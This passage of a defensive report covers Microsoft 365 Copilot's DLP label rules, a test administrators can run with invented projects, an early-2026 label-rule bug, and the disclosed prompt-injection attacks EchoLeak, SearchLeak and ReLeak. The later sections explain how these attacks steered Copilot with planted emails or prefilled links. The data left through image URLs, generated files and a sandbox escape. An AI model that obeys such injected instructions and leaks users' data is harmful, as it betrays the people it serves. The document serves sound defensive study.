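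Developers can already try the approach, but it is not a setting in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental option in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. In Agent Framework, developers have to label data sources themselves, and the software treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether such data should be untrusted by default.

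## Testing the controls, and what disclosed flaws show about them

Copilot may fail to apply a correctly configured DLP rule, as happened for several weeks in early 2026. A company can check its own tenant for this failure with a few harmless test items.

### A test with made-up projects

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test that is easy to repeat. The writer's tenant had a DLP rule blocking the "Confidential" label. The writer sent an email with that label about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat to search for information about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label.

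That email tested one folder, Sent Items. A fuller test covers every place where the company keeps sensitive material:

1. Choose a test account that the policy covers, and invent a different project name for each test item, so that it is clear which item an answer came from.
2. Put the project name in the title and an invented detail only in the body, such as a budget of 4,173 euros for "Project Marzipan".
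3. Save labelled files in SharePoint, in OneDrive and on the account's computer. Place labelled emails in the Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, Archive and any shared mailbox the account can open.
4. Add an unlabelled item to each place, with its own project name.
5. Once Copilot can find the unlabelled items, ask about every project in each app where employees use Copilot. Record whether it returns the detail, only the title, or nothing.

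The unlabelled items show whether Copilot can search that place. If Copilot finds neither item in the Archive folder, Microsoft's search may not have indexed them yet, so the test doesn't show whether the rule works.

If Copilot returns the budget of a labelled project, the rule has failed in that case, unless the budget came from a type of item the rule doesn't cover, such as a calendar invite. A title alone counts as a pass, because the rule does not hide titles.

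To test the external-email rule, the administrator sends an unlabelled email about another invented project from a private address and asks Copilot about it. A colleague then forwards the email to the test account. If Copilot can now answer, the rule does not cover forwarded text.

Administrators should repeat the tests when Microsoft changes the service. For example, a test on a locally stored file could have failed in March 2026 and passed in July, after Microsoft extended the label rule to such files. Running the tests about once a month is also worthwhile, because Microsoft can introduce a flaw without warning.

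A passed test shows that the rule blocked the test items that day, but not how many of the company's real sensitive files are labeled correctly. Testers have little need to try an actual injection, because the rule is meant to exclude an item whatever the prompt asks for.

### The label rule's failure in early 2026

Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails that their DLP policies should have blocked. In service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to have the problem. On 10 February Microsoft said a fix was rolling out, and it expected to finish by 24 February.

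At least 20 days passed between the first report and the announcement of the fix. The error may have existed for much longer. Office 365 for IT Pros called on Microsoft to publish a report explaining whether the error had always been there or a later change had introduced it.

The site's own tenant was affected, but the writer learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. The fix had arrived by then, so the successful Project Bunny test shows that the rule worked after the fix. If people who write about these policies professionally could miss the failure, most administrators probably would too. The writer points out that confidential emails obviously go to Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release. A customer running the test above would also have caught the error.

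If a quarter of the labelled items in the earlier example were in those two folders, *e* would fall to 0.75 and the number of exposed sensitive items would double from 100 to 200 (500 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75)).

Microsoft told reporters in February that the error had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is probably true, and it is reassuring about ordinary use. The two folders hold emails that the user wrote, so Copilot was mostly summarising people's own writing for them.

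But this does not settle the question for prompt injection, where the attacker relies on what Copilot can read for the user. The DLP rule exists to block items that the user is allowed to open, since permissions already block the rest. No source reports that an attacker exploited the error, but an injection that succeeded during those weeks could have reached emails that a company thought it had excluded.

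Encryption probably would not have protected the emails in these folders either, because the user would usually have been the one who encrypted them and so would have kept full rights to them.

A draft exposed by an injection may contain a redundancy letter or an offer price that the company has not yet decided to send. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that exposing drafts could seem less important because nobody else has received them, but I would not rank them lower for that reason.

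### EchoLeak

Three disclosures between June 2025 and December 2026 describe complete attacks on Copilot, from the attacker's first message to the data leaving the company. Microsoft has fixed all the flaws, and there is no known case of criminals using them.

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. When the team published it on 11 June, Fortune (2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

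The attack arrived in an email, which could come from any address. According to Aim Labs' account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, the email was worded as if its instructions were for the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection filter did not recognise it as an attack. The email could also make Copilot omit it from the sources cited under the answer.

The attacker could steal anything in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes an answer. This included the conversation so far, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. The attack sent the data out as part of an image's address. Microsoft allowed Copilot's page to load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, which passed the data on.

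*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, dates Microsoft's full fix to May 2025. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything.

### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that needed one click from the victim. A link to a genuine microsoft.com address opened Copilot's enterprise search with a prompt already filled in, and Copilot carried out the attacker's instructions.

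According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, SearchLeak could reach whatever the user had permission to open, including emails, calendar entries and indexed files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The most urgent targets were sign-in codes and password-reset links, which often stay valid for several minutes. Unlike EchoLeak, which took what was already in the model's context, SearchLeak let the attacker choose what to search for, so an attacker could do serious damage without access to many files.

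The data again left through an image address. Microsoft's safeguard stopped the browser from treating Copilot's answer as web code, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser requested the image while Copilot was still writing, and Bing, which was on the approved list, fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

Sources disagree on the flaw's severity score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 out of 10, while The Next Web found 6.5 in both that database and Microsoft's record. Neither score measures how much data a company could have lost, which depends on what the employee who clicked could open.

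### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed the three ReLeak attacks on 3 December 2026. According to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), each attack began, like EchoLeak, with an email that the victim did not have to open, and Copilot could then take confidential data from anything the user had permission to access. The researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

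The attacks differed in how the data left:

- **Images:** Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar route, but with a click. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November.
- **Generated files:** Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. In tests this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the document, as Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124132, on 11 November.
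- **Code:** Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation says has no network access. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, on 17 September.

Faisal reports that Microsoft also made these fixes on its servers. Agents that companies build in Copilot Studio and Agent Builder can use the same code feature, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

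### Would the controls have helped?

The table compares the attacks with the two DLP rules. "Stated" means the point appears in a source, and "inferred" means it follows from how the rule and the attack work.

| Attack | Would excluding labelled items have reduced the loss? | Would the external-email rule have blocked the entry? | Did the fix lie elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Probably, for labelled files (inferred) | Yes, in principle (stated by Reddy and Gujral), but the rule did not exist yet | Yes, on Microsoft's servers (stated) |
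| SearchLeak | Partly, if the rule covered enterprise search (inferred) | No, because the attack came through a link (inferred) | Yes, on Microsoft's servers (stated) |
| ReLeak | Probably, for all three exits (inferred) | Probably, if the email came directly from outside (inferred) | Yes, on Microsoft's servers (stated) |

Everything in the first column is inferred. Aim Labs' account of EchoLeak does not say whether items excluded by DLP stayed out of reach, and neither do the reports on SearchLeak by The Next Web and Expert Insights or those on ReLeak by Antipov, Faisal and Pixel Magazine. The closest statements are more general. Reddy and Gujral write that an assistant "can only exfiltrate what it can see", and The Next Web says that letting Copilot index less content would reduce what a future flaw could reach.

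Aim Labs wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, "no admin configuration" could have prevented EchoLeak. This seems right about blocking the attack's entry, because Microsoft began previewing the external-email rule only in June 2026, more than a year after the fix. But a company could still have limited the loss. Removing excess permissions in early 2025 would have left less data at risk, and the label rule for files was already in preview. The rule did not protect labelled emails until Microsoft began previewing that part in June 2025.

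Even a working label rule would have left some of EchoLeak's targets exposed. The attack could take the earlier conversation, which might include a paragraph an employee had pasted from a confidential contract. The contract's label does not carry over to the pasted text.

Labels would also have done little to protect the sign-in codes in SearchLeak, which arrive in automated emails that nobody labels. Expert Insights notes that the code may be in the subject line. The external-email rule could not have stopped the malicious link, but it might have kept the codes away from Copilot, since many of these emails come from outside domains. The table does not show this possible benefit, which again depends on whether the rule covered enterprise search.

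The external-email rule was at least available in preview when Cato reported the ReLeak flaws, between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak fails if Copilot ignores outside email. Their argument applies to ReLeak too, but they ran no experiments, and a forwarded copy of an outside email could still have got through.

The best argument for excluding data is that Copilot cannot leak a file it never reads, whichever route an attacker uses. Microsoft had to fix the routes themselves in several rounds, first Teams, then Bing, then Bing again along with generated files and code.

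Exclusion also matters before a flaw is fixed. EchoLeak took about four months from report to full fix, and the ReLeak image flaw took at least twelve weeks. Customers did not know about the flaws during that time, so the permissions and rules they had already set up were the main protection they controlled.

The researchers have a commercial interest in how companies respond to these flaws. Aim Security was developing its own guardrails against such attacks and recommended them in its EchoLeak post. Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025, sells AI security and DLP products, and Varonis sells tools for controlling access to data. Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real, but claims that existing settings could not have helped call for more caution, since a company that believes them is more likely to buy another product.

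Microsoft has the opposite incentive, because it sells the licences that the DLP rules require. It is well placed to replace the inferences in the table with evidence by rerunning the old attacks on an unpatched test system that contains one labelled file and a DLP rule that blocks that file.
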